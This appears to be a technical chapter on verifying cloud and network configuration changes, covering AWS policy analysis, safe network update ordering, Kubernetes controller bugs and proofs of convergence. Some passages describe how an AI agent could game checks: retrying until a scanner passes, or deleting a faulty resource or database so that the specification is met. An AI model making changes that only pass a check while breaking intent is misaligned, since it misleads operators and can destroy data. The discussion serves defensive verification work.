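An AWS access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Each statement specifies the requester, action and resource it applies to, and sometimes further conditions. A request succeeds if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. The order of the statements doesn't matter.

In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, a tool that turns an access policy into a formula. With allow statements *A*₁ to *A*ₘ and deny statements *D*₁ to *D*ₙ, the formula is:

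(*A*₁ ∨ … ∨ *A*ₘ) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ … ∨ *D*ₙ)

An engineer writes the specification as a second access policy that limits what the proposed policy may allow. Zelkova then checks whether the proposed policy allows any request that the second one does not.

One example is an access policy for a university course that lets everyone read every file, except that students can't read the exam answers. Anyone who isn't a student can read the answers, including strangers on the internet, even though the policy seems to protect against this. If the limit allows reading only from the university's network, a stranger's request from outside that network satisfies the policy but breaks the limit.

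A small change in wording can also make a safe access policy unsafe. In one example, a message queue accepts messages only if their source equals one named topic. A variant adds a prefix to the condition's operator so that it applies to "all values" of the source. If a request gives no source, there are no values to check, so the condition holds and anyone can send messages to the queue. A scan that only looks for a condition naming the right source would pass both versions.

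Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of requests a day in 2018. In a sample of one million, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. Fast answers aren't guaranteed, because wildcards in text patterns make the problem PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. Two standard solvers failed to determine whether any text matches the pattern ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b, where the asterisk stands for any characters. No text does, since the first asterisk in the second pattern can match the extra b. AWS therefore runs several solvers in parallel, including one it built for such patterns, and uses the first answer.

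If none of its solvers finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown". A system that uses Zelkova to approve an agent's changes has to treat "unknown" as a rejection. Otherwise, it could approve an unsafe access policy that was too hard to analyse in time.

Checking access policies one at a time can also give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni et al., 2025) gives the example of Ace, a role in account 111 that asks to read a storage bucket called Photo in account 222. Photo's policy allows account 111 but doesn't mention Ace, so on its own it appears to give Ace no access. But account 111 can pass its access on, so AWS grants the request if Ace's own policy allows the read. An agent could therefore give Ace access to Photo by editing only Ace's policy, and a separate check of Photo's policy would miss it.

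Their tool models how AWS combines access policies and calls Zelkova for each one. It handles about two million requests a week, with a median response time of 182 milliseconds and 99% of responses within 349 milliseconds. One team at Amazon uses it before changing the access policies that apply across its whole organisation. The team checks whether a change would allow access that should never be possible or remove access that applications need, similar to the two requirements on the firewall.

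The answers can be trusted only if the model matches the real authorization engine, and the evidence that it does comes from testing. Barnett and colleagues compared the two on about 1,500 combinations of access policies and requests, and the model and the engine gave the same result every time. A program written from AWS's public documentation got two unusual cases wrong, and AWS changed the documentation.

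Customers can run some of these checks before deployment. An AWS check tests whether a resource's access policy grants public access. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that Zelkova's definition of "public" includes allowing more than a certain number of internet addresses. Passing the check therefore doesn't prove that the owner trusts every allowed address.

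*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a practitioner talk, describes a simplified version of Zelkova that the speakers built. They agree that it is best used for checks before deployment, but argue that access policies likely don't need formal guarantees. That may be true for people who reuse a few familiar templates. The message queue is a counterexample, because a reviewer could easily miss the extra prefix. The case for proof is also stronger when an agent keeps revising its change until a check passes, since repeated attempts give it more chances to land on something unsafe that the check misses.

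### IaC-Guard-V and repairs that pass a scan

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested how well language models repair faulty configuration files. Of the 70 files, 50 were for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from written descriptions, and 20 were for Kubernetes. Three models worked on each file under three prompting strategies, giving 630 runs. A repair counted as a "verified fix" if the file could be parsed, passed the rule that had flagged the fault, and did not fail any rule it had previously passed.

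All three gates use Checkov, a scanner that compares files with a library of rules. Despite the name, none of the gates is a proof, because no solver searches for a case that breaks a specification. A "verified fix" is a file on which Checkov no longer reports the original fault and reports no new kind of fault.

| Model | Terraform, plain prompt | Terraform, prompt naming the rule | Terraform, with scanner feedback | All 70 files, plain prompt | All 70 files, with scanner feedback |
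|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% | 61.4% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% | 60.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% | 48.6% | 78.6% |

The main comparison, between repair rates of 32–50% in one attempt and 68–92% with feedback, covers only the Terraform files. The Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all 20 under every strategy.

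In the feedback runs, a model had up to three attempts and received Checkov's output after each failure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to encrypt a server's storage but turned off its public address instead. The scan detected the mistake, and the second attempt was correct.

The plain prompt didn't tell the model which rule to satisfy, so some of the failures may have been reasonable repairs of a different problem. Naming the rule lowered the Terraform rates further. Chauhan suspects that the required output format caused errors and that models fixed the named resource but missed the same fault elsewhere in the file. In the feedback tests, Checkov supplied both the feedback and the final score, and the files came from its own test suite. The improvement is real, but it mainly shows that models can satisfy a scanner once they have its output.

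The gates can reject good repairs and accept bad ones. In two files, they rejected repairs because a different resource broke the same rule. The third gate compares only the names of the failed rules, so if a file already contains one unencrypted volume, a repair could add another and still pass. As defined, the gates would also accept a repair that deleted the faulty resource from a file containing other resources. Chauhan measured the size of each patch but rejected none for being too large.

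Scanners also do poorly on faults that involve several resources. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning* gives the example of privilege escalation, where someone uses limited permissions to gain broader ones. Such escalation often depends on how resources in different services are related. Chauhan's set included one rule about dependencies between resources, and no model satisfied it.

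A solver could replace the scanner in the same loop, with its witness as the feedback. Every accepted file would then satisfy the specification, whichever model wrote it. A model with a 32% pass rate would just have more files rejected and finish fewer tasks than one with a 92% pass rate.

### The path, the data and the unwritten requirements

A check of the final configuration can miss a dangerous change because it doesn't cover the states the system passes through on the way. The three-replica upgrade, for example, ends in the same configuration whether or not the agent takes the whole service offline during the change.

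A proof that a configuration meets its specification doesn't guarantee that applying it will preserve existing data. When someone removes a resource from a Terraform file and applies the change, Terraform normally deletes the real resource. Suppose the specification requires every database to be encrypted. A file with no databases satisfies it, so an agent could remove an unencrypted database from the file and the result would pass even a solver's check. Adding encryption can also delete data if the provider can't encrypt existing storage, because Terraform then has to delete the old storage and create new, empty storage. To catch either case, the check has to compare the new configuration with the current one and include a requirement such as "no change deletes a database".

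A configuration can also be valid without being what the user wanted. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati et al., 2025) tested language models on 458 Terraform tasks. When the models had structured information about the available resources, 75.3% of the configurations were technically valid, but only 62.6% also matched the written statement of the user's intent. About one valid configuration in six therefore failed to do what the user had asked.

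Even the repaired firewall has this problem. The proof covers port 5432, but the agent's two rules still open 1,000 other ports to every address on the internet. If the server also runs a remote-desktop program on port 5900, anyone can now reach it. The configuration still passes because the specification doesn't cover that port.

Comparing the old and new configurations can reveal such changes without a complete specification. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* describes a Batfish query that finds how two networks differ in where a packet can go. For the firewall, a solver can look for packets that the new rules admit and the old ones blocked. It would find 1,000 ports newly open to all 2³² addresses. A tool can report these combinations of address and port, about 4.3 trillion in all, in one line as "ports 5000–5431 and 5433–6000, from anywhere". Someone still has to notice that the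 second range includes port 5900 and know what runs there.

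## Are the states during a change safe as well?

A solver can verify that the configurations before and after a change are safe without checking any state in between. Those states can be unsafe even when the change involves only two devices.

### Two routers, two orders

Routers *a* and *b* forward packets to a destination *d*. In the old configuration, *a* sends its packets to *b*, and *b* sends everything to *d*. In the new one, *b* sends its packets to *a*, and *a* sends everything to *d*. Every packet arrives under either configuration. Foerster (2026), in *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees*, uses this pair to show what can go wrong on the way:

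| Rule on *a* | Rule on *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| old (to *b*) | old (to *d*) | all packets arrive |
| new (to *d*) | old (to *d*) | all packets arrive |
| old (to *b*) | new (to *a*) | packets loop between *a* and *b* |
| new (to *d*) | new (to *a*) | all packets arrive |

If the agent updates *a* first, the network never enters the looping state. If it updates *b* first, each packet circulates until its counter runs out and a router drops it. If it sends both commands at once, the updates can happen in either order, because the agent doesn't control which router finishes first. To rule out the loop, it has to update *a*, wait for confirmation and then update *b*.

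Updating a large network one router at a time is slow, so operators group the updates into rounds. Routers in the same round may finish in any order, and the next round starts when all of them have finished. A round of 20 routers can pass through any of 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of old and new rules. Foerster proves that a single check covers them all. The check draws an arrow from each router to every router it might forward to during the round, under old or new rules, and looks for a cycle. If there is no cycle, no combination can contain a loop. If there is a cycle, it leaves each router on it by only one arrow, so some combination of finished and unfinished updates contains that loop.

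If *a* and *b* change in the same round, the drawing includes *a* → *b* and *b* → *a*, which form a cycle, so the round is unsafe. If *a* changes in the first round and *b* in the second, the first drawing has the arrows *a* → *b*, *a* → *d* and *b* → *d*, and the second has *a* → *d*, *b* → *d* and *b* → *a*. Neither drawing has a cycle.

For a single destination *d*, a loop-free order always exists. One such order is to update the routers by their distance from *d* in the new configuration, nearest first. Each updated router then forwards to *d* or to a router that already has its new rule, so its packets arrive. A packet at any other router follows the old route until it reaches *d* or an updated router. But this order takes as many rounds as the longest new route has steps.

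Finding the smallest number of rounds is much harder. Foerster shows that deciding whether two rounds are enough is NP-complete, even when a safe three-round schedule is already known. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns a logical formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses into a network of 4*n* + 4*m* + 2 routers. Updating certain routers in the first round represents making parts of the formula true, and a loop appears if those choices contradict one another or leave a clause unsatisfied. The network therefore needs two rounds if some assignment satisfies the formula and three if none does.

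Finding a good schedule therefore takes a lot of computation, but a short program can check any schedule an agent proposes. It looks for cycles in each round and rejects the schedule if it finds any.

### When no order works

The guarantee for a single destination depends on how much a router changes in one step. *Optimal Consistent Network Updates in Polynomial Time* (2016) considers updates in which each switch changes only once, replacing its whole forwarding table. Suppose *a* and *b* also serve a second destination, *e*, with their roles reversed, so that the old route to *e* runs from *b* through *a* and the new one from *a* through *b*. Traffic to *d* is safe only if *a* changes first, but traffic to *e* is safe only if *b* changes first, so some packets loop in either order. A safe order exists if each router can change its two rules separately.

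A change can create hazards other than loops. In *Abstractions for Network Update* (2012), Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues describe an entry switch that spreads traffic over three filtering switches, F1, F2 and F3. The specification requires the network to block SSH, a remote login protocol, from unknown and guest machines and allow all other traffic. At first, F1 handles unknown and guest machines and blocks their SSH traffic, F2 handles students, and F3 handles faculty. When the load on F1 grows, the operator wants F2 to take over the guests and F3 to handle students as well as faculty.

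If F2 starts blocking SSH first, students lose SSH access they are entitled to. If the entry switch changes first, guests' SSH traffic passes through F2 unchecked. The safe plan changes the entry switch in two steps. It moves the students to F3, waits until F2 has processed the packets already on their way, makes F2 block SSH, and only then sends the guests to F2.

Reitblatt and colleagues add that no such plan exists if F1 and F3 are to swap roles and the operator can only add one part of the new configuration at a time. This is easy to verify, because all four possible first steps break the specification:

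| First step | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 stops blocking SSH | unknown and guest machines can use SSH |
| F3 starts blocking SSH | faculty lose SSH |
| Entry switch sends unknown and guest traffic to F3 | unknown and guest machines can use SSH |
| Entry switch sends faculty traffic to F1 | faculty lose SSH |

A detour avoids this problem. The entry switch can temporarily send faculty traffic to F2, which leaves F3 empty so that it can start blocking SSH. Traffic from unknown and guest machines then moves to F3, F1 stops blocking, and faculty traffic moves to F1, with a wait for packets in transit before each filter changes. "No safe order exists" therefore applies only to a particular set of allowed steps. A search that allows temporary settings can find a safe order even when none exists using only the old and new settings, but it has many more states to consider. In this case, F2 also needs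 enough spare capacity for the faculty traffic.

### Letting each packet see one version

Reitblatt and colleagues also give a method that needs no clever ordering. It works in two phases:

1. The switches inside the network receive the new rules alongside the old ones. The new rules apply only to packets stamped with the new version number.
2. Once all the new rules are in place, the switches at the edge start stamping incoming packets with that number.

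The old rules can be deleted once the last packet with the old stamp has left the network. Every packet follows either the old configuration or the new one from start to finish, a guarantee that Reitblatt and colleagues call per-packet consistency.

Changing all the routers at the same instant would give a weaker guarantee. Suppose router *a* sends a packet to router *b* just before both change. Router *b* then follows its new rule and sends the packet back to *a*, which forwards it to *d*. The packet arrives, but by a path that neither configuration contains. It would violate a specification that forbids packets from passing the same router twice.

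The main theorem concerns trace properties, which describe the path a single packet takes. If a trace property holds in both the old and new configurations, it holds at every moment of a per-packet consistent update. Reitblatt and colleagues verified the proof in Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. For trace properties, an engineer can therefore again check just two fixed configurations with tools like Batfish, without searching the intermediate states.

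The theorem doesn't extend to properties that depend on many packets together. For example, a link may be able to carry 10 gigabits a second. The old configuration puts 6 gigabits a second of video on it, and the new one moves the video elsewhere and puts 6 gigabits a second of backups on the link. If the edge switch for backups starts using the new stamp before the edge switch for video does, the link has to carry 12 gigabits a second, so it drops some packets even though every packet follows a permitted path. Connections between two machines also span many packets, so Reitblatt and colleagues define a stronger version, per-flow consistency, that keeps all packets of one connection on the same configuration.

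Versioning also requires switches to hold two sets of rules during the update, which can double the memory they need, and the second phase has to wait for the first. Sukapuram and Barua (2023), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the basic method doesn't specify how to detect that the last old packet has left, so it doesn't establish when the old rules can safely be deleted. *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (2016) describes a general trade-off between how much consistency an update preserves and how fast it runs.

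The agent could do the equivalent for the three-replica service by starting three new replicas beside the old ones, directing new requests to the new set, and stopping the old set once its last request has finished. The service would never drop below three running replicas, but it would briefly need machines for six.

### Two agents and one limit

The methods so far assume that one program plans the whole change. The proof for the guarded service similarly treats the guard's check and the stop that follows as one transition. On a live system these are often separate steps, and another program can act between them.

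Suppose two agents share the service. Agent A checks and finds three replicas running, and then agent B does the same. A stops replica one, and then B stops replica two. Both checks were correct at the time, and either stop alone would have been safe, but only one replica is still running. The unsafe states that the guard had made unreachable can be reached again in four steps.

Many systems defend against interference by giving each object a version number and refusing a write if the object has changed since the writer last read it. This check doesn't help here because A changed replica one and B wrote only to replica two.

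*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a financial example of the same failure. Two agents share a budget of $100,000, and each sees only its own part of the accounts. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase alone is within the budget, but together they total $105,000. Database researchers call this write skew.

In Sterling's remedy, agents only propose changes, and a single program that sees the whole state decides on them. If that program approves the $45,000 first, only $55,000 is left, so it refuses the $60,000; if it approves the $60,000 first, it refuses the $45,000. An engineer could also divide the limit in advance, for instance into $45,000 and $55,000. The agents would then not need to coordinate, but the second could never spend $60,000, even if the first spent nothing. Neither remedy works if an agent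 can spend the money another way.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

A check that had gone stale also started the DynamoDB outage, which involved no AI agent. AWS attributes the outage to a latent defect in conventional automation that put a live system into a state the same automation could not repair.

DynamoDB's customers find the database through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. The planner and enactors in the TLA+ model of this outage represent real programs, the DNS Planner and three copies of the DNS Enactor. Each copy applies the Planner's plans to Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. The copies run independently in separate data-centre zones so that updates continue if one zone is lost.

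An Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied, then applies it to each name in a list. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually delayed and had to retry several names, while a second quickly applied a newer plan to every name. By the time the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name, its check was out of date, and it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. As in the model, the second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the active plan, and the name lost all its addresses.

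At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that needed to use that name to open a new connection to DynamoDB in the region began to fail. The deletion also left the automation in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to fix it by hand. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and had restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

The system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, holds a lease on each server and relies on DynamoDB to maintain it. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and all leases were restored by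 5:28 a.m., about three hours after the original fault was fixed.

The design already used atomic writes, which either happen completely or not at all. Each Enactor replaced a plan in a single Route 53 transaction, so no name could end up with half of one plan and half of another. But the Enactor compared its plan with the previous one earlier, outside the transaction.

*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) reproduces the fault in SPIN, based on AWS's account, using one Planner and two Enactors. The invariant is that nothing deletes the active plan. SPIN found a violation of a closely related property in a run that stored 23,201 states. In the counterexample, the clean-up first skips the slower Enactor's plan because it is too recent, then deletes it once it has become active. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* builds on this model.

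Younas fixes the model by making the problematic statements run as one indivisible step. The real system kept them separate so that Enactors could work in parallel without long waits. A narrower fix would repeat the comparison inside the transaction for each name, so that an older plan could never replace a newer one. Another would have the clean-up check that a plan is not active before deleting it, with the check and the deletion in one transaction. With only this last fix, the name could still lead to outdated addresses, but it would not be empty.

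The reconstruction convincingly explains how the active plan disappeared. It explains less well why the automation stayed stuck, because in Younas's code DNS becomes valid again once an Enactor successfully applies another plan. He had no access to AWS's internal design and says that the model simplifies it. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race before turning them back on.

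### Controllers that see an old cluster

Kubernetes controllers constantly face the same hazard, because they usually read from a local copy of the cluster's state that may lag behind. Sun, Luo and colleagues built the tool Sieve to test how well controllers cope (*Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers*, 2022). Sieve runs a normal task, such as adding replicas to a database, and records how the cluster changes. It then repeats the task while disturbing the controller's view of the cluster, and compares the two runs.

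The disturbances come in three forms. Sieve can crash a controller between two writes, show it an earlier state of the cluster, or make it miss a change altogether. In ten popular controllers, these tests exposed 46 new bugs, of which developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22 when the paper appeared:

| What the controller faced | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A half-finished change after a crash | 11 | RabbitMQ's controller records a volume's new size, crashes before requesting the extra storage, and never requests it |
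| An earlier state of the cluster | 19 | A MongoDB controller sees an old order to delete a database and deletes its live successor of the same name |
| A missed change | 7 | A Cassandra controller doesn't see that a pod is being deleted and never removes its storage |
| No specific disturbance (found along the way) | 9 | A controller assumes that Kubernetes always lists pods in the same order |

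Twelve of the bugs could take an application offline, and eight could lose data. Some appear only with precise timing. For example, one requires the controller to crash within a window of about 0.7 milliseconds during a task that lasts more than seven minutes, so random crashes would almost never trigger it.

Comparing final states revealed 28 of these bugs. Sieve found another 17 only because it also counts how often the controller creates and deletes each object along the way. In one of them, a controller deleted the proxy that routes requests to a database and later created it again. The cluster ended in the correct state, but users could not reach the database for a period before that.

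Sieve skips disturbances that can't affect what the controller does. For the MongoDB controller, this reduced 144,233 possible tests to 584. Testing each controller took less than seven hours on 11 machines, and only 8 of 227 reported failures were false alarms. Sieve was run on only two to five tasks per controller, so a clean result proves nothing about other tasks. The method would also be harder to apply to an AI agent, because Sieve relies on a controller doing the same thing whenever it sees the same state, and an agent built on a language model may act differently in two undisturbed runs. Such an agent may also take far longer than a controller to act on a state after reading it, which leaves more time for the state to change.

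Kubernetes has since added a partial defence. According to Kubernetes (2026), four built-in controllers in version 1.36 do nothing while their local copy is older than their own last write. This check doesn't cover changes by anyone else, so if an agent edits an object, a controller may still act on the version from before the edit.

### What atomic reconciliation covers

*Garen* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes each pass of a controller atomic. It splits the controller's code into small blocks and identifies which parts of the cluster's state the current pass depends on. If another program makes a conflicting change to any of those parts, the pass doesn't take effect. Garen also tries the writes in Kubernetes' dry-run mode before committing them, to make sure that the cluster would accept them all.

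Garen keeps its overhead low by watching only the relevant state. FriendliAI's *Rethinking AI Inference Kubernetes Cluster Consistency with Atomic State Reconciliation* (2026) compares it with a simpler version that detects conflicts coarsely. Under heavy load, the simpler version kept retrying after false conflicts, and the delay in placing pods rose by up to 1,202%. Garen added less than 3%, on clusters of up to 1,000 nodes. The company published the research itself, so independent measurements would be welcome. The paper also reports an analysis of 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers, many still unresolved, and says Garen fixed 18 of those without manual code changes.

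This kind of atomicity would be enough for the two agents that each stop a replica, provided that the system treats each agent's decision as depending on all three replicas. A's stop changes replica one, so B's stop fails. When B tries again, it finds two replicas running, and the guard blocks it. If the system tracked only the replica that B wants to stop, it would detect no conflict, and the service would drop to one replica.

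Atomicity doesn't make the state after each step safe. Updating router *b* before router *a* creates a loop even if each update is atomic. Atomicity also doesn't correct a bad decision, since an atomic deletion of the wrong database still deletes all of it. And it can't stop two controllers with conflicting rules from undoing each other's work. In the oscillations that Kivi found, every eviction and placement could be atomic and use fresh data, and the pods would still move back and forth.

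## Is a change guaranteed to finish?

A cluster can move pods back and forth forever, never settling, without breaking a safety property. Ruling this out requires proving a liveness property, which is harder than proving a safety property. For the guarded three-replica service, the safety proof only had to cover what a single step can do. A proof that the upgrade finishes also has to show that steps keep happening, that one is always available until the upgrade is complete, and that the steps can't cycle through the same states.

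An agent can stay safe by doing nothing. *T* lists what can happen but doesn't require anyone to act, so it allows a run in which all three replicas stay old forever. An engineer therefore has to add a *fairness assumption*, which excludes runs that put off a possible action forever. Weak fairness means that if an action stays possible from some moment on, it eventually happens. Strong fairness also covers actions that are impossible at times, as long as they keep becoming possible again.

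The difference matters when programs interfere with each other. Suppose another program keeps restarting replica two. The guard lets the agent stop replica one only while all three replicas are running, so each restart blocks the agent until replica two is running again. Under weak fairness the agent may never stop replica one, while under strong fairness it eventually does, but neither assumption sets a time limit.

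### A score that falls with every step

The upgrade will finish if the guard stays in place and the agent can stop only old replicas and start only new ones. If each old replica scores 2, each stopped one 1 and each new one 0, the total starts at 6. Stopping an old replica or starting a stopped one in the new version lowers the total by one. The total can't go below zero, so no run has more than six steps. This is a ranking argument, and the total score is called a ranking function.

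The limit alone doesn't rule out a run that gets stuck halfway. But while the total is above zero, a step is always available. If a replica is down, the agent can start it. If none is down, all three are running and at least one is old, so the guard allows the agent to stop an old one. A run can therefore end only at zero, with three new replicas. The upgrade takes exactly six steps, or 2*n* for *n* replicas, if someone keeps taking an available step and every start succeeds.

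All 20 safe states are still reachable under these rules, but only 24 of the 48 transitions remain. The removed transitions include those that let the agent endlessly stop a replica and restart it in the old version.

The change still finishes if the number of crashes is finite. Each crash of a new replica raises the total by one, so the agent may need one more step. No state has a total above 6, so at most six steps remain after the last crash.

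The check that a step is always available is easy to overlook. Suppose again that the guard reads a stored count, and the agent stops a replica in two writes, first lowering the count from three to two and then stopping the replica. If the agent crashes between the writes, three replicas are running but the count is two. The guard then blocks every stop, and there is no stopped replica to start, so the upgrade can never finish, although the service remains safe.

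A model that leaves out the count allows the stop, so it would miss this dead end. Extra transitions cause only false alarms in a safety proof, but in a termination proof they can hide a state where the real system has no step left.

### When the new version won't start

Now suppose the new version can fail to start and leave the replica down. A failed start leaves the total unchanged, so the ranking argument no longer proves that the change will finish. An agent that retries forever satisfies weak fairness because it is always acting, but it may never finish. The engineer could assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. That is reasonable if the machine is briefly overloaded, but not if the new version crashes whenever it reads its settings.

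A budget restores the limit. Each failed start costs one unit, and so does each return of a stopped replica to the old version. Once all *r* units are gone, the agent can't return any more replicas, and the next failed start ends the run. The new ranking function is the total score plus twice the remaining budget:

- An ordinary step lowers it by 1.
- A failed start lowers it by 2.
- A return to the old version raises the score by 1 and lowers the doubled budget by 2, so it lowers the sum by 1.

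The sum starts at 6 + 2*r*, so a run has at most 6 + 2*r* steps. This limit includes the failure that ends the run, because the sum is still at least 1 while a replica is down. With *r* = 2, a run has at most ten steps.

The run now always ends, but it may end in an undesirable state. If the new version never starts, the agent might stop replica one, try three times to start its replacement, and give up. Two old replicas are still running, which is safe, but the next crash would leave only one. An engineer who wants safe termination has to include an acceptable way to give up in the specification.

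One way is a separate return to the old version, in which the agent may stop only new replicas and start only old ones. This return takes at most six more steps if the old version still starts, by the same argument with the scores reversed (new 2, down 1, old 0).

### Eventually stable reconciliation

This problem is harder for controllers, because they have to work from whatever state an earlier crash left behind. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a ZooKeeper controller that creates a network service, then a configuration object, then the servers. If it crashes after the first step, it restarts, detects the service and proceeds as though the configuration object existed too, so it never creates that object, however often it runs. In 16 popular controllers, two earlier testing tools had found 70 bugs that kept the cluster from ever matching its desired state. These made up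 69% of all the bugs the tools detected.

Tests can't show that a change is guaranteed to finish. A tool that observes a controller from outside can't distinguish a stuck controller from a slow one, as Sun, Gu and colleagues (2024) explain in a shorter article, also called *Anvil*.

The property that Sun, Ma and colleagues prove instead is called eventually stable reconciliation, or ESR:

∀*d*. □(□desire(*d*) ⇒ ◇□match(*d*))

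Here *d* is a description of a desired state, desire(*d*) means that *d* is the current description, and match(*d*) means that the cluster currently matches *d*. The symbol □ means "now and at all later times", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". The formula means that if a description stops changing at any point in a run, the cluster eventually matches it and then keeps matching it.

ESR requires ◇□match(*d*), which means that the cluster must eventually match its description and keep matching it. With the two symbols reversed, □◇match(*d*) only requires the cluster to match again and again, which an oscillating cluster like those that Liu and colleagues found with Kivi can do. The first □ in the ESR formula makes the property apply after any history, including a half-finished change.

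If the description never stops changing, the formula is true even if the cluster never matches any version of it. The formula guarantees only the reconciliation that follows the last change. But a controller can't detect which change is the last, so it has to treat each one as if it were. Sun and colleagues therefore expect a controller that satisfies ESR to reach any desired state that stays the same for long enough, though ESR doesn't define how long that is.

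### What Anvil assumes and how the proof works

Anvil is a framework for writing controllers in Rust and proving ESR for them. The developer proves that the code matches a mathematical model of the controller and that the model satisfies ESR in a modelled Kubernetes environment. The Verus verifier checks both proofs using the Z3 solver.

In the modelled environment, messages can arrive in any order, any request can fail, and the controller can crash at any point and lose its memory. Other programs change the same objects. Three assumptions keep this environment from blocking progress forever:

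- The controller and the other components are weakly fair.
- Crashes and failed requests can happen any number of times but eventually stop.
- Kubernetes' built-in controllers eventually stop competing for the same object.

The last assumption is needed because Kubernetes rejects a write based on an outdated version of an object. The built-in StatefulSet controller, which manages groups of servers that store data, keeps writing status reports to an object that the verified controller must also update. Without the assumption, each report could arrive just before the verified controller's write and make Kubernetes reject that write.

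Data centres never stop having faults, so in practice the assumption means that faults pause for long enough for the controller to finish. The theorem again doesn't specify how long that is. Sun and colleagues chose this assumption as a compromise, because a proof that allowed only one crash would guarantee little, and a controller that crashes at every step can't finish anything.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the environment eventually becomes stable, meaning that faults and conflicts have stopped and the description no longer changes. Old messages complicate this part because a controller may send a request for one description and then crash, and the request may arrive after the user has replaced that description. The proof has to show that all such old messages eventually leave the network.

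The second part shows that, in a stable environment, the controller reaches the desired state from any starting point. The developer proves that the current pass ends, that a new one begins, and that a pass from the beginning creates or corrects every object, so they don't have to follow every half-finished pass to the desired state.

Most of the individual steps use a rule called WF1, which shows that a condition *P* leads to a condition *Q* through an action *A*. The developer has to check that any step from *P* leads to *P* or *Q*, that *A* leads to *Q*, that *A* is possible whenever *P* holds, and that *A* is weakly fair. In the three-replica upgrade without crashes or failed starts, *P* could be "the total is 6", *Q* "the total is 5", and *A* "the agent takes any available step". Chaining six uses of the rule shows that the total eventually goes from 6 to 0. At 0 the agent has no steps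 left, so the service stays in that state, and the upgrade meets ESR's requirement for the description "three new replicas".

### Three verified controllers

Sun and colleagues built controllers for ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit, and compared each with a widely used unverified one:

| | ZooKeeper | RabbitMQ | FluentBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of controller code | 1,134 | 1,598 | 1,208 |
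| Lines of proof | 8,352 | 7,228 | 8,395 |
| Lines to be trusted | 950 | 548 | 828 |
| Time to check the proof on a laptop | 154 s | 151 s | 96 s |
| Average pass, verified controller | 439 ms | 439 ms | 195 ms |
| Average pass, unverified controller | 212 ms | 690 ms | 221 ms |

The trusted lines include the theorem statements, the assumptions and the unverified code. Anvil adds 7,817 more trusted lines, which all three controllers share.

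Proving ESR for the ZooKeeper controller took about two person-months, including the time to work out the method. The other two controllers took about two person-weeks. The proofs are also practical to maintain. The team added 28 features to a basic FluentBit controller. On average, each took less than a day and changed 47 lines, 19 of them in the proof.

The verified ZooKeeper controller takes about twice as long per pass as its unverified counterpart, which skips some unnecessary updates. The difference hardly matters, because a pass accounts for less than 1% of the time a cluster takes to reach its desired state. Tasks such as restarting containers take up most of the rest.

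The attempt to prove ESR exposed bugs that tests had missed. One left the ZooKeeper controller stuck after a crash during scaling. The unverified controller had a similar bug, even though Sieve's developers had already tested it extensively. In the RabbitMQ controller, a naming rule copied from the official controller could give two clusters' network services the same name. The controller then kept switching the shared service between the two clusters' descriptions, so neither cluster could settle.

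ESR doesn't restrict what happens before the system reaches the desired state. Because shrinking a RabbitMQ cluster can lose data, the team proved a separate safety property, that the number of replicas never decreases. Their first version only forbade users to lower the number in a description. But a user could delete the description and write a new one with a smaller number. If Kubernetes hadn't yet cleaned up the old cluster's objects, the controller would shrink them to match the new description. The corrected controller waits for the clean-up.

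After completing the proofs, the team ran 993 functional tests and 854 crash tests and found one bug. The real controller got stuck when given certain wrong settings that leave ZooKeeper running but unable to accept writes. The proof was valid, but it relied on a trusted model of ZooKeeper's interface that left out those settings.

The meaning of match(*d*) also limits the guarantee. For ZooKeeper, it compares *d* with objects in Kubernetes' data store, such as the one that records how many servers there should be. The StatefulSet controller starts those servers, so match(*d*) can be true while servers are still failing to start. In 2024, Sun and colleagues were building verified versions of this and two other built-in controllers. *Verification and Testing of Cloud Infrastructure Systems* (Sun, 2025) proposes replacing existing controllers with verified ones one at a time and testing the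 rest in the meantime. Tests can also catch faults where verified and unverified programs interact.

### KUBEDIRECT and cheaper proofs

*KUBEDIRECT* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims the same kind of convergence for a much faster design. The system is a version of Kubernetes for services that may have to start tens of thousands of short-lived programs in a minute. Its scaling controllers send messages directly to one another instead of through Kubernetes' central server.

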